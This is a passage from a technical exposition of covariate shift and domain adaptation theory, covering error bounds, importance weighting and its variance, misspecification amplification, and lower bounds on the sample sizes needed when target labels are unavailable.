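The inequality keeps the two errors close, but the two classifiers can still be very different. In the three-point example, suppose the source has probability 0.4 at the origin, 0.3001 at x and 0.2999 at z. Its best half-space contains x alone and is wrong only at z, for an error of 0.2999. Now suppose the target has 0.01 less probability at x and 0.01 more at z. Its best half-space contains z alone and has an error of 0.2901, while the source's best half-space has a target error of 0.3099. The difference is 0.0198, almost 2τ, so the factor of 2 cannot be dropped in general.

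These two half-spaces disagree on 60% of inputs in either domain. The choice between them hardly matters to someone who only wants predictions, but someone who reads the classifier as a description of the data would conclude from one domain that label 1 belongs to the side of x, and from the other that it belongs to the side of z.

The two bounds from the first section are loose here. The joint error λ is 0.5902 and half the HΔH-distance is 0.01, so the first bound limits the target error of the source risk minimiser to 0.2999 + 0.01 + 0.5902, or about 0.90. Mansour and colleagues' bound gives the same total, because the disagreement between the source and target risk minimisers contributes 0.6. The simple bound S(h ≠ y) + τ gives 0.3099, which equals the actual target error. The other two are loose because λ and the disagreement term are large whenever H is badly misspecified and several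 of its classifiers are nearly tied for lowest error, even if the domains barely differ.

But τ is rarely this small in practice. Total variation is at least half the HΔH-distance, so it is about 0.9 or more for the newspaper and biomedical text in the part-of-speech experiment. A guarantee of being within 1.8 of the best possible error is then useless, because error never exceeds 1.

### Squared error removes the protection

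The argument above also assumes that the loss from a mistake is at most 1. If the loss lies between 0 and B, the same steps give an excess of at most 2Bτ. Feng and Tian accordingly assume a bounded loss when they extend the theory to regression, where the label is a number. Squared error is bounded only if the labels and predictions are, and without a bound, a tiny shift can greatly increase the loss.

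Suppose H contains the lines y = ax, and the learner chooses the slope a to minimize squared error. In the source, x and y are always 1. The target is the same except that 1% of its inputs are at x = 100, where y is −100. Covariate shift holds because a single rule gives y at both inputs, and the total variation distance between source and target is 0.01.

On the source, the best slope is 1 and the risk (the expected squared error) is 0. On the target, the risk of slope a is

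0.99 (1 − a)² + 0.01 (100 + 100a)².

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, give a general formula for the best linear fit under any input distribution. For a line through the origin, the best slope is the average of x times μ(x) divided by the average of x², where μ(x) is the mean of y at x. On the target this is

(0.99 − 100) / (0.99 + 100) ≈ −0.98.

The formula averages the ratio μ(x)/x with weights proportional to x². Inputs at 100 make up only 1% of the target but get 99% of the weight, and the ratio there is −1, so the best slope moves from 1 almost to −1. This new slope has a target risk of about 3.9. The source slope has a target risk of 400, because one time in a hundred it predicts 100 where the answer is −100, a squared error of 40,000. For 0-1 loss, a shift of the same size could have added at most 0.02 to the risk.

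Unlike total variation, the discrepancy reflects the danger here. The squared difference between the predictions of two slopes a and b is (a − b)²x², which averages (a − b)² on the source and 100.99(a − b)² on the target. If the slopes are limited to the range from −1 to 1, the largest gap between these two averages is 4 × 99.99, or about 400. In the example with odd and even points, total variation reflected the danger and the discrepancy did not. A learner with a few hundred unlabelled target inputs would almost certainly notice the ones at 100, and could tell that errors there would greatly increase the loss.

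The failure can occur even when the source includes data at x = 100. Suppose one source input in a million is at that point, with its correct label of −100. The best source slope is then about 0.98, and its target risk is about 392. A learner would reach this slope even with unlimited source data, because the examples at 100 are too rare to change the fit much.

The best predictor can differ between source and target even when the labelling rule is as simple as a parabola. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) fit a line through the origin to data in which y is x² plus noise. The shift is large, with source inputs normally distributed around −10 and target inputs around 10, both with standard deviation 1. The best slope is about −10.2 for the source and 10.2 for the target. At x = 10, where y averages 100, the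 source line predicts about −102.

Labelled source data sometimes contain a hint that the model class is too simple. If the true relationship is curved, the fitted line depends on which inputs are in the sample, so slopes vary between samples more than the usual formulas allow, even when y has no noise. Buja and colleagues compared the usual standard errors with bootstrap ones, which come from refitting the model to resampled data and do not assume that the model is right. In a regression about homelessness across 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the standard error for the share of industrial buildings was 0.321 by the usual formula and 0.577 by the bootstrap. Uneven noise can also produce such a gap, so the gap does not prove that the class is too simple. In the slope example with all source inputs at 1, there is no hint because the line fits the source perfectly.

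### When the class contains the rule

If y at x = 100 in that example is 100 instead of −100, the line y = x is the true rule everywhere. To make the example more realistic, we also add noise with variance 1 to every label. The learner's estimate of the slope is the average of its m source labels, which has variance 1/m. The target's average x² is 100.99, so the expected excess risk on the target is 100.99/m, or about 0.01 with ten thousand source examples. The same shift in the inputs caused an excess risk of almost 400 in the original example, however much data the learner had, but here the learner can make up for it with about a hundred times as many examples as it would need without the shift.

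Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short proof that the risk minimisers coincide for maximum likelihood in general. If the labels at every input x follow the model with true parameters θ*, then the expected log-probability that the model assigns to the label at each x is highest at θ*. This is because any other parameters fall short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Since θ* is best at every input, it is also best on average over the inputs of either domain.

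This alone does not make source data sufficient. Other parameters may do equally well on the source and badly on the target, as would happen if every source input were at x = 0, where all slopes predict the same thing. (Adding the even-odd rule to the thresholds had this defect: H then contained the true rule, but the source could not distinguish it from "always 0".) The source risk therefore has to rise as the parameters move away from θ*. Fisher information measures how steeply it does so. Write I_S for the Fisher information on the source, I_T for the same quantity on the target, and p for the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, maximum likelihood on m source examples has an excess target risk of at most

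c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(p/δ) / m,

where c is a constant and Tr is the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. With one parameter, the trace is just the ratio of the two Fisher informations. In the slope example it is 100.99.

They also prove a matching lower bound. Once m is large enough, every learner, even one designed with full knowledge of both input distributions, has an average excess risk of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50m) for some parameters in the range considered. So where the theorem applies, unlabelled target data can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by at most a constant factor, whereas in the three-point case they were decisive.

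The result can hold even when the domains are far apart and the weight ratio C is zero. Suppose a linear regression has ten input variables, all standard normal in the source, and the target has the same spread but a mean ten units away. The total variation distance is above 0.999999, and C is zero because the density ratio is unbounded. Yet the trace is only 110, compared with 10 without the shift. For a large enough sample, the bound is eleven times what it would be without the shift, and it still goes to zero as m grows.

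The conditions are of a different kind:

- The model has to contain the whole true distribution of y given x, including its noise. (For the slopes of a linear regression to be the same under every input distribution, less is enough. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, note that the mean of y only has to be linear in the inputs, whatever the noise looks like.)
- The source Fisher information has to be invertible, so that the source data determine every parameter.
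- The training loss has to have a single local minimum, although Ge and colleagues relax this for one model in which θ and −θ fit equally well.
- The third derivatives of the loss need a bound, and the sample averages of its first and second derivatives have to settle down at the usual rate.
- The sample size has to exceed a threshold, which can be high. For logistic regression it grows like p⁴, or a hundred million for a hundred parameters, though Ge and colleagues say that this figure may be larger than necessary.

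Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption of a well-specified model is becoming more realistic because modern models have enough parameters to express almost any rule. This argument has some merit, but the same models tend to violate the theorem's other conditions. In a neural network, for example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function, so the training loss has many minima and the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

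Covariate shift can also cause problems when the class almost contains the true rule. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study classes in which some member is within ε of the true rule at every input. That member has a squared error of at most ε² in any domain, but the source risk minimiser can have a target error of nearly ε²/C even with unlimited data. They call this effect misspecification amplification.

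Their construction uses two candidate functions. Suppose 4% of source inputs and all target inputs fall in a region A, so that C is 0.04. The first candidate is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in both domains. The second is exactly right outside A and off by slightly less than 0.5 inside it, so its source error is just under 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The learner therefore picks the second candidate, even though its target error is almost 0.25, almost 25 times that of the first.

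Amortila and colleagues avoid this with disagreement-based regression. The method compares two candidates only on source inputs where their predictions differ by at least some multiple of ε (three is enough), then selects the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the example, the two functions differ by 0.1 outside A and by about 0.4 or more inside it, so a cut-off of 0.3 leaves only the inputs in A, where the first candidate is clearly better. In general, the method's target error approaches a constant times ε², whatever the value of C, and it needs no target data, labelled or unlabelled.

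It does need a candidate that is nearly right at every input. In regression, it is reasonable to hope for one. But when classifiers output 0 or 1 and the labels follow a fixed rule, a classifier that is off by less than 1 at every input is right at every input, and a misspecified class contains no such classifier. None of the half-spaces in the three-point case qualifies, so a learner restricted to them has to find out where the target inputs fall.

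## Reweighting the source data: a success and a failure that look alike to the learner

A learner that knows where the target inputs fall usually uses this knowledge to reweight the source data. A mistake on a source example counts for more if inputs like it are common in the target, and for less if they are rare. In the three-point case, a learner that sees target inputs only at x and the origin gives the source examples at z a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 3/2.

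### Two ways to choose the weights

In importance weighting, the weight of a source input x is w(x) = T(x)/S(x), a ratio of densities if the inputs are continuous. Write e(x) for the chance that a classifier h errs on x. The weighted source error of h is then

Σ S(x) w(x) e(x) = Σ S(x) · (T(x)/S(x)) · e(x) = Σ T(x) e(x) = T(h ≠ y).

The average weighted mistake on the source sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target error, and it does not involve λ or d. The identity assumes covariate shift, which makes e(x) the same in both domains, and overlap, which makes S(x) positive wherever T(x) is, so that we can divide by S(x).

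The learner usually has to estimate w, commonly by training a classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives x a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

Mansour and colleagues choose the weights without estimating this ratio. They minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. For 0-1 loss, each pair of hypotheses in H defines a region where the two disagree, and the discrepancy is the largest gap, across these regions, between the total weight of the source points in a region and the fraction of target points in it. Minimising this gap is a linear program. The number of constraints is finite because regions that contain the same sample points impose the same constraints.

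For thresholds, a shortcut is to sort all the points and give each source point a weight equal to the fraction of target points between it and the next source point on its right. This assumes that no target point lies to the left of every source point. The largest of these fractions is the remaining discrepancy. No other weights can give a smaller discrepancy, because the gap between two neighbouring source points is a disagreement region with no source points in it to weight. The method works even if the two domains have no inputs in common.

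### The same data, two opposite outcomes

Ben David and colleagues used two examples to answer whether reweighting always beats plain training. In both examples, H is the class of thresholds, and the source is uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target is uniform between 0.9 and 1, and its labels are all 1 in one example and all 0 in the other.

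Plain training minimises source risk, which gives the threshold t = 0.7. This threshold is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, so its source error is 0.1. A threshold above 0.9 is wrong everywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, so its source error is at least 0.2. The classifier from plain training therefore outputs 0 on the entire target.

Importance weighting gives source examples between 0.9 and 1 a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0. The examples between 0.9 and 1 all have the label 1, so the learner moves the threshold above them. With m = 1000 there are about a hundred of these examples, and a threshold just above the highest one outputs 1 on about 99% of the target. The discrepancy-minimising weights have nearly the same effect. They may also give a little weight to the last source point before 0.9, which has the label 0, but not enough to change the outcome.

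Compared with plain training, reweighting lowers the target error from 1 towards 0 if the target labels are 1, and raises it from 0 towards 1 if they are 0.

| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance d | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lowest source error in H | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest target error in H | 0 | 0 |
| Target error of plain training | 1 | 0 |
| Target error of reweighting, for large samples | 0 | 1 |
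| Covariate shift | holds | fails |

The values of λ come from t = 1 in the first case, where the source error is 0.2, and from t = 0.7 in the second, where it is 0.1. The target error is 0 in both cases. The interval from 0.9 to 1 has probability 0.1 under the source and 1 under the target, so the distance is twice the difference, or 1.8. The paper prints half this value because it leaves out the factor of 2 in its definition.

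The learner gets the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled target inputs in both cases, so it cannot tell whether reweighting will help or hurt. In the general version, a stretch of width 2ε with the label 0 is followed by a target of width ε, so λ is 2ε or ε, and d is 2(1 − ε). Shrinking ε makes λ arbitrarily small, yet reweighting still helps in one case and hurts in the other.

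Reweighting can fail even when it reduces the distance almost to zero, because the error bound, applied to the reweighted source, contains the joint error of the *reweighted* source and the target. The reweighted source is nearly uniform between 0.9 and 1, with the label 1. If the target labels are also 1, t = 1 classifies both correctly, and the new joint error is 0. If the target labels are 0, the two errors of any classifier add up to about 1, so reweighting has removed a distance of 1.8 but raised the joint error from 0.1 to about 1.

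### A version that satisfies covariate shift

In the case where reweighting fails, covariate shift does not hold, since an input such as 0.95 has the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Someone with good reason to assume covariate shift can therefore rule out this case. The weight ratio C is 0.1, so the source covers the target. Under covariate shift, the source examples above 0.9 then give the correct target labels, and reweighting succeeds where plain training fails.

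Ben David and colleagues repair the example by interleaving source and target points, as in their construction for small distances, but only between 0.9 and 1. Of the 2N points there, those in odd positions belong to the source and those in even positions to the target. The source spreads probability 0.9 uniformly from 0 to 0.9, labelled as before, and the remaining 0.1 evenly over its N points, all labelled 1. The target is uniform over its own N points, which are again either all labelled 1 or all labelled 0. No input has positive probability in both domains, so covariate shift holds in both cases. The same thresholds as before give λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, and d is still about 1.8.

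The true density ratio is now useless, because it is 0 at every source point. But a learner that fits a smooth ratio to the samples would estimate a ratio of about 10 above 0.9 and about 0 below it. Discrepancy minimisation would also put nearly all the weight above 0.9. Both methods would predict 1 on almost the whole target, whether the target labels were 1 or 0.

The repaired example proves that, for every r > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a target input distribution on which no learner is guaranteed to succeed. For any learner and any sample sizes m and n, these target inputs can be labelled so that covariate shift holds, λ is at most r, and the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

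The proof uses the general version of the example, with ε below 1/4 and no larger than r/2. Both labellings satisfy covariate shift, and both have λ ≤ 2ε ≤ r. The learner's data have the same distribution under either labelling, and the target errors of any hypothesis it returns add up to 1 across the two labellings, so the two-labellings argument applies unchanged.

A simpler example proves even more. Let the source lie entirely below 0.9, with every label 1, and let the target lie between 0.9 and 1. The thresholds t = 0.9 and t = 1 are both perfect on the source. The first is also perfect on the target if the labels there are 0, and the second if they are 1, so λ is exactly 0 either way. The example needs only two members of H that agree at one input, where the source can be placed, and disagree at another, where the target can be placed. The published theorem guarantees such a pair by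 requiring more than two members of H whose regions of label 1 are nested inside one another on some set of inputs. A class with only "always 0" and "always 1" has no such pair, so a learner that knew λ was small could output the most common label in the source.

Interleaving is still worthwhile because it answers the objection that, in the simpler example, the target lies in a region where the learner has no data. With interleaved points, every target input has a labelled source point arbitrarily close to it, but the learner still fails.

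In this theorem λ tends to 0 while d tends to its maximum of 2, whereas in its counterpart for small distances d tends to 0 while λ tends to 1 for one of the two labellings. Mansour and colleagues use a different term in place of λ, the disagreement between the source and target risk minimisers, measured on the source. Using that term does not help here. The disagreement is at most 3ε in general, and in the repaired example it is 0.3 when the target labels are 1, and 0 when they are 0.

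For methods such as support vector machines, Mansour and colleagues prove that when the discrepancy is small, training on the reweighted source data gives nearly the same loss on every input as training on labelled target data. But the simplest form of this guarantee assumes that the target's labelling rule belongs to H and agrees with the labels of the source examples. When the target labels are 0 in the repaired example, no threshold matches both the target labels and the source labels, because neighbouring points have opposite labels.

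The learner's worst-case error also shrinks with the distance. In the simpler example, suppose only a fraction τ of the target lies above 0.9 and the rest has the same distribution as the source. Then d/2 is τ, λ is still 0, and the two possible errors add up to at least τ, so the larger one is at least τ/2. A classifier with no source error has a target error of at most d/2 = τ by the first bound. If a tenth of the target lies above 0.9, the best learner's worst-case error is between 5% and about 10%.

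### What reweighting costs when it is justified

Suppose now that covariate shift and overlap both hold and that the learner knows the weights. The weighted error is then correct on average, but it can vary greatly from one sample to another. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analysed this variation. The weights have mean 1 under the source. Write M₂ for their second moment, the source average of w². The variance of the weights is M₂ − 1, and the largest weight is 1/C. For a single classifier h and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

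T(h ≠ y) ≤ (weighted error on the source sample) + 2 log(1/δ)/(3Cm) + √(2 M₂ log(1/δ)/m).

For a finite class H, log(1/δ) becomes log|H| + log(1/δ). The bound's last term usually dominates, and it is the same size as it would be with about m/M₂ unweighted examples. In the first example above, w is 10 on a tenth of the source, so M₂ is 10. With a thousand source examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.26, compared with 0.08 without shift. Getting back to 0.08 takes ten thousand examples, because nine tenths of them have weight 0.

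Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the second moment is real. If H contains a classifier that is always wrong, and m is large enough relative to the weights, then the weighted error of some member of H differs from its target error by at least √((M₂ − 1)/(4m)), with at least some fixed positive probability.

Often the weights have no upper limit. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless" and gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, yet w(x) grows without limit as x increases. The second moment of the weights stays small, however. For two such distributions with means μ apart, M₂ is exp(μ²), which is 1.0025 here. Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite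 M₂ is enough for learning with unbounded weights, although their margin of error shrinks like m^(−3/8), up to a logarithmic factor, rather than m^(−1/2).

But exp(μ²) grows quickly, from 2.7 when the means are one unit apart to about 8,100 when they are three units apart. In the earlier linear regression with a mean ten units away, M₂ is e¹⁰⁰, so importance weighting is hopeless. Ordinary maximum likelihood loses only a factor of eleven there because the model is well-specified. Even for a misspecified class, weighting helps only if the learner can tolerate the variance.

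If the source is much narrower than the target, M₂ is infinite. For normal distributions, this happens when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit with mixtures of two normal distributions in the plane. When the ratio of standard deviations was 0.75, importance weighting learned the task fairly quickly. At 0.3, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. The few source points far from the centre get enormous weights, and the choice of classifier depends almost entirely on them.

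A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, which adds some bias but reduces variance. In the experiment with a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the top 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues had more success sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average. Dividing the weights by their sum keeps each below 1, but a single weight can still outweigh all the others.

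### Estimating weights that have no upper limit

Several papers from 2026 still allow unbounded weights but no longer assume that the learner knows them. They all assume that the source covers the target, so none applies to the interleaved points.

Large weights are hard to estimate because they occur where source inputs are rare. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore start with the ratio of the target density to a mixture of the source and target densities. For an equal mixture, this ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2. They estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, cap the estimate, convert it to an estimate of w, and use the result to weight a kernel regression.

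If all moments of w are finite and there are enough unlabelled inputs, the regression error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, as it would with known weights. With m labelled examples, the number of unlabelled inputs needed from each domain is m^(1 + 1/(2ι)), where ι measures how smooth the mixture ratio is. For the least smooth ratios that the theorem allows, ι is 1/2 and the number is m², so ten thousand labelled examples would require a hundred million unlabelled inputs from each domain, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes the well-specified case, in which the true regression function belongs to the kernel class. Weighting matters least in this case, and Liu and colleagues leave the misspecified case open.

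In *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Xing and Xu (2026) prove similar results for neural networks with capped weights. They require w to have a finite moment of some order above 2, and the rate improves as this order rises. When the learner has to estimate w, they also require the capped ratio to be smooth and w to stay above some positive number.

Their simulations show that estimated weights can do harm. With 500 subjects, 25 measurements of each, and unbounded weights, a network trained without weights had over four times the mean squared error of one trained with the true weights, and estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones. But with bounded weights, the network with estimated weights had about nine times the error of the one with no weights. This may be partly because the method sets aside half the source data to estimate w. The unweighted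 network does well here because, as Wang and colleagues prove, unweighted training already achieves the best possible rate when w is bounded and the network class can approximate the true function.

*Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (Liu and Guo, 2026) estimates the logarithm of w with boosted decision trees, a sum of small trees that the algorithm fits one after another. The guarantee covers the trees the algorithm produces rather than an ideal best fit, and it allows both w and 1/w to be unbounded. It requires each domain to cover the other, the logarithm of w to be smooth, every round of fitting to remove a fixed fraction of the remaining error, and the tails of w and 1/w to be exponentially thin. The tail condition excludes even Shalizi's two nearly identical normal distributions, because w is an exponential function of x there and its tail is too heavy.

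Better estimates of w do not reduce M₂, and much of M₂ may come from features unrelated to the label. Suppose ten independent, normally distributed features each shift by one standard deviation, but only one affects the label. Weighting on all ten gives an M₂ of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while weighting on the relevant one gives about 2.7. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use the source labels to learn a lower-dimensional representation, then estimate the weights within it. They prove that the convergence rate can depend on the number of learned dimensions instead of the number of original inputs. With ten inputs, two learned dimensions and the lowest whole-number smoothness, the bound on the excess risk improves from about m^(−1/12) to about m^(−1/4).

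This result assumes that the weights are bounded and that the representation retains everything the input reveals about the label, in both the source and the target. Source labels cannot confirm that the representation does so in the target. In the repaired example, all the source points above 0.9 are in odd positions, so the source labels give a learner no reason to retain whether a position is odd or even. But when the target labels are 0, that distinction determines the label.

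## Overlapping inputs and two candidate classifiers: why the data needed still grow without limit

Every learner fails on the interleaved points because no target input ever occurs in the source. Ben-David and Urner proved a lower bound for a case where the inputs do overlap. Every target input is at least half as likely under the source as under the target, so the weight ratio C is at least 1/2. Covariate shift holds, and the HΔH-distance is exactly 0. H contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner knows that one of them is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would show which one, but without it the learner may need more data than anyone could collect.

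### One set, two halves

Let X be a finite set of possible inputs, split at random into two equal halves. Inputs in one half have the label 1, and those in the other have the label 0. The source distribution is uniform over X. The target distribution is uniform over one of the halves, and the learner is not told which. For example, if a filter represents each message only by which of 40 particular words it contains, X has 2⁴⁰ members, or about 1.1 trillion.

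This example meets all the assumptions:

- **Covariate shift.** Each input has one label, whichever domain it comes from.
- **Weight ratio.** Each input has source probability 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of inputs in X. Those in the target's half have target probability 2/|X|, so C is 1/2.
- **Distance.** Two members of H disagree either nowhere or everywhere. Both domains give these regions the same probability, 0 or 1, so d is 0.
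- **Target error.** All target inputs have the same label, so one of the two classifiers makes no mistakes on them.

The joint error λ, however, is 1/2. Each classifier is wrong on half of the source. For the one that is perfect on the target, its source and target errors add up to 1/2, and for the other they add up to 3/2, so λ is the smaller sum. The first bound then limits the target error of either classifier to 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. Dividing the source error by C also gives 1.

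In *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, a doctoral thesis that contains the full proof, Urner (2013) finds the result surprising partly because the two input distributions are so similar by both measures. The weight ratio does limit how much the distributions can differ, but the zero distance does not, because d is 0 for any two distributions when H contains only these two classifiers. The total variation distance between the domains is 1/2, the largest value that a weight ratio of 1/2 allows.

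A richer class would not change much, though. Suppose the inputs lie along a line and H contains all threshold classifiers. If half of a trillion points are chosen at random, they are spread so evenly among the rest that d is typically about 0.0000025. The joint error is still very close to 1/2, one threshold still fits the target perfectly, and the learner receives exactly the same data.

### Waiting for a coincidence

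The learner has m labelled source inputs, roughly half with each label, and n unlabelled target inputs. If an input occurs in both samples, its source label is the label of every target input, and the learner has solved the task. Without such an overlap, the learner has almost no information about the target's label, because the split is random and the labels of other inputs do not reveal which half a given input belongs to.

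Working out how long this takes is a version of the birthday problem. With 365 possible birthdays, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share one, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair may match. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so a match becomes likely once the size is around the square root of the number of possible birthdays.

Only matches between a source input and a target input count here. There are mn such pairs, and each matches with probability 1/|X|, so the expected number of matches is mn/|X|. With a trillion possible inputs, 387,000 source examples and 387,000 target examples, the expected number is 0.15, and the chance of seeing at least one match is about 14%.

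A sample without matches still contains a little information about the target label. If it includes more source examples labelled 1 than labelled 0, then more 1s than 0s have gone unmatched, which makes 0 very slightly more likely to be the target label. A proof has to show that this information is too weak to matter.

Urner does this through a problem called Left/Right, in which a statistician has one sample from each of two unknown distributions and must decide which of the two produced a third sample. The first sample, labeled 0, and the second, labeled 1, together form the source data, and the third is the target data. A learner that adapts to this target also solves Left/Right. Urner shows that nobody can reliably solve Left/Right for the two halves of X when the samples contain no repeated points.

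A more direct argument gives the same rate. We hold back one extra target input from the learner, then label it with the learner's classifier. A successful learner has target error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so it mislabels the extra input with probability at most ε + δ.

Now swap each of the n + 1 target inputs with a random partner from the other half of X. Each target input moves to the opposite half and takes that half's label, and the half that now contains the target inputs becomes the target. This gives another task of the same kind, exactly as probable as the original, in which the same target inputs all have the opposite label. The source examples keep their labels unless one of them is a target input or a partner. There are at most 2(n + 1) such inputs, so the probability that any of the m source examples is among them is at most 2m(n + 1)/|X|.

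If none is, the learner has the same data in both tasks and, as in the two-labellings argument, must be wrong in one of them. Averaged over all the splits and both choices of target, the probability of a mistake is therefore at least

½ − m(n + 1)/|X|.

With 387,000 examples of each kind and a trillion inputs, that is 0.35.

### How many examples are too few

Ben-David and Redko and colleagues state the theorem as follows. For every finite X, and for every ε and δ with ε + δ < ½, no learner succeeds on all the pairs of domains that meet these assumptions if

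m + n < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X| ).

For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.6 × 10¹²), or about 775,000 examples.

The thesis instead gives the smaller of √(ln 2 · |X|) and √(ln(1/(2(ε + δ))) · |X|), minus 1, which comes to about 833,000 in the same case. The direct argument confirms both figures by giving a higher lower bound. In the direct argument, m(n + 1) must be at least (½ − ε − δ)|X|. Since m(n + 1) is at most a quarter of (m + n + 1)², the total must be at least about 1.1 million. In every version, the required number of examples grows like √|X|.

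The theorem's minimum grows quickly with the number of features, from about 800 examples for 20 yes-or-no features to about 812,000 for 40 and over 800 million for 60. H still contains two classifiers and has VC dimension 1. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that some sample size works for every distribution, however many inputs are possible. Urner concludes that this does not hold in domain adaptation if the learner knows only that some member of H fits the target. It would hold if some member of H also fitted the source.

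The condition on m(n + 1) is more informative than the one on m + n because it shows how labelled and unlabelled data can replace each other. In the trillion-input case, a learner with 1,000 labelled source examples needs about 300 million unlabelled target inputs. This may be worthwhile where labels are expensive, and Ben-David and Urner give a method whose large sample can be mostly unlabelled target data.

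For this family of tasks, the number of examples needed is also roughly proportional to the square root of |X|. A learner that copies the label of the first match it finds, and guesses at random if it finds none, has an error probability of about ½ exp(−mn/|X|). When |X| is 10¹², this falls to 0.1 with about 1.27 million examples of each kind.

### The same obstacle with smooth labels

A random split gives similar inputs unrelated labels, which is unlikely in a realistic task. We can avoid this by assuming that labels change only gradually. Suppose an input consists of k features, each between 0 and 1, and let ℓ(x) be the probability that x has the label 1. The labelling rule has Lipschitz constant L if ℓ(x) and ℓ(x′) always differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Two inputs that are certain to have opposite labels must then be at least 1/L apart.

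Ben-David and Urner get around this assumption by spacing the inputs out. If L is a whole number, a grid with spacing 1/L has L + 1 points along each side of the cube and (L + 1)ᵏ points altogether. Any two of them are at least 1/L apart, so every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s is allowed. (Between grid points ℓ can pass through intermediate values, but neither domain has any inputs there.) Placing the two halves on this grid shows that no learner succeeds on all such tasks if

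m + n < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) (L + 1)ᵏ ).

The thesis states this inequality backwards, as a condition for success. The proof makes the correct direction clear, and Redko and colleagues state it correctly.

If L = 9, points whose labels are certain and opposite are at least a ninth of the cube's side apart. With 12 features, the grid has 10¹² points and the minimum is again 775,000 examples. With 20 features, the minimum is about 7.7 billion. Each additional feature multiplies it by √(L + 1), or about 3.2 in this case. Smooth labels and overlap together make a guarantee possible, but this lower bound means that the sample size in any such guarantee must grow exponentially with the number of features.

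### Impossible at any sample size, or only at a given one

A learner with no target labels fails on both the two halves and the interleaved points, but more data helps with only one of them.

| | Interleaved points, N per domain | Two halves of X |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ratio C | 0 | 1/2 |
| Distance d | 2/N | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 1/2 |
| Joint error λ | 1 − 1/N or 0, depending on the target labels | 1/2 |
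| Lowest target error in H | 0 | 0 |
| Best worst-case target error with unlimited data | 1/2 | 0 |

The interleaved input distributions can stay fixed whatever sample sizes the learner chooses. In the two-halves construction, an adversary chooses the set X after the learner has set its sample sizes, and makes X too large for them. If X were fixed first, a learner that kept drawing samples would eventually see a target input with its source label.

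Dong and colleagues also consider the limit of their average target error as both samples become infinite, which shows this difference. The learner then knows both input distributions and the label of every input that can occur in the source. For the two halves, this includes every target input, so the best learner's average error falls to 0. For the interleaved points with equally likely labellings, the error stays at 1/2.

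The two halves still count as a failure under the earlier definition of success, because no fixed sample sizes work for every finite X. In practice, though, the remedy for a failure depends on whether the source covers the target. If it does, collecting more unlabelled data may be worthwhile; otherwise, only target labels or a further assumption will help.

A learner with far fewer than √|X| examples cannot tell which situation applies, since its two samples will most likely share no inputs in either case. It would have to accept the assumption about C without testing it.

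The lower bound also affects importance weighting when the weights are unknown. In this example the correct weight w(x) is 2 on the half of the inputs where the target lies and 0 on the other half. A learner that knew these weights would need only one source example with a positive weight, and three examples include one with probability 7/8. The second moment of the weights is only 2, so the bounds of Cortes and colleagues for known weights are quite favourable here. Urner points out that this does not contradict the theorem, because the large amount of data is needed to find the weights. For that step, Cortes and colleagues refer to an earlier analysis which assumes that every labelled source input also occurs in the unlabelled target sample. The amount of target data needed to ensure this grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

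### Whether the shift is to blame

In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) argue that people have read too much into the theorem, mainly because the example is already hard without any shift. Suppose the target is the same as the source, uniform over all of X. The learner then has to predict the labels of both halves, but it knows only the labels of inputs it has seen and can only guess the rest. After m labelled examples, its error is therefore about ½(1 − 1/|X|)ᵐ. (The paper's formula also wrongly counts errors on inputs the learner has seen, but the conclusion stands.) If X contains a trillion inputs, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 1.6 trillion labelled examples, far more than the few million that are enough for the shifted task.

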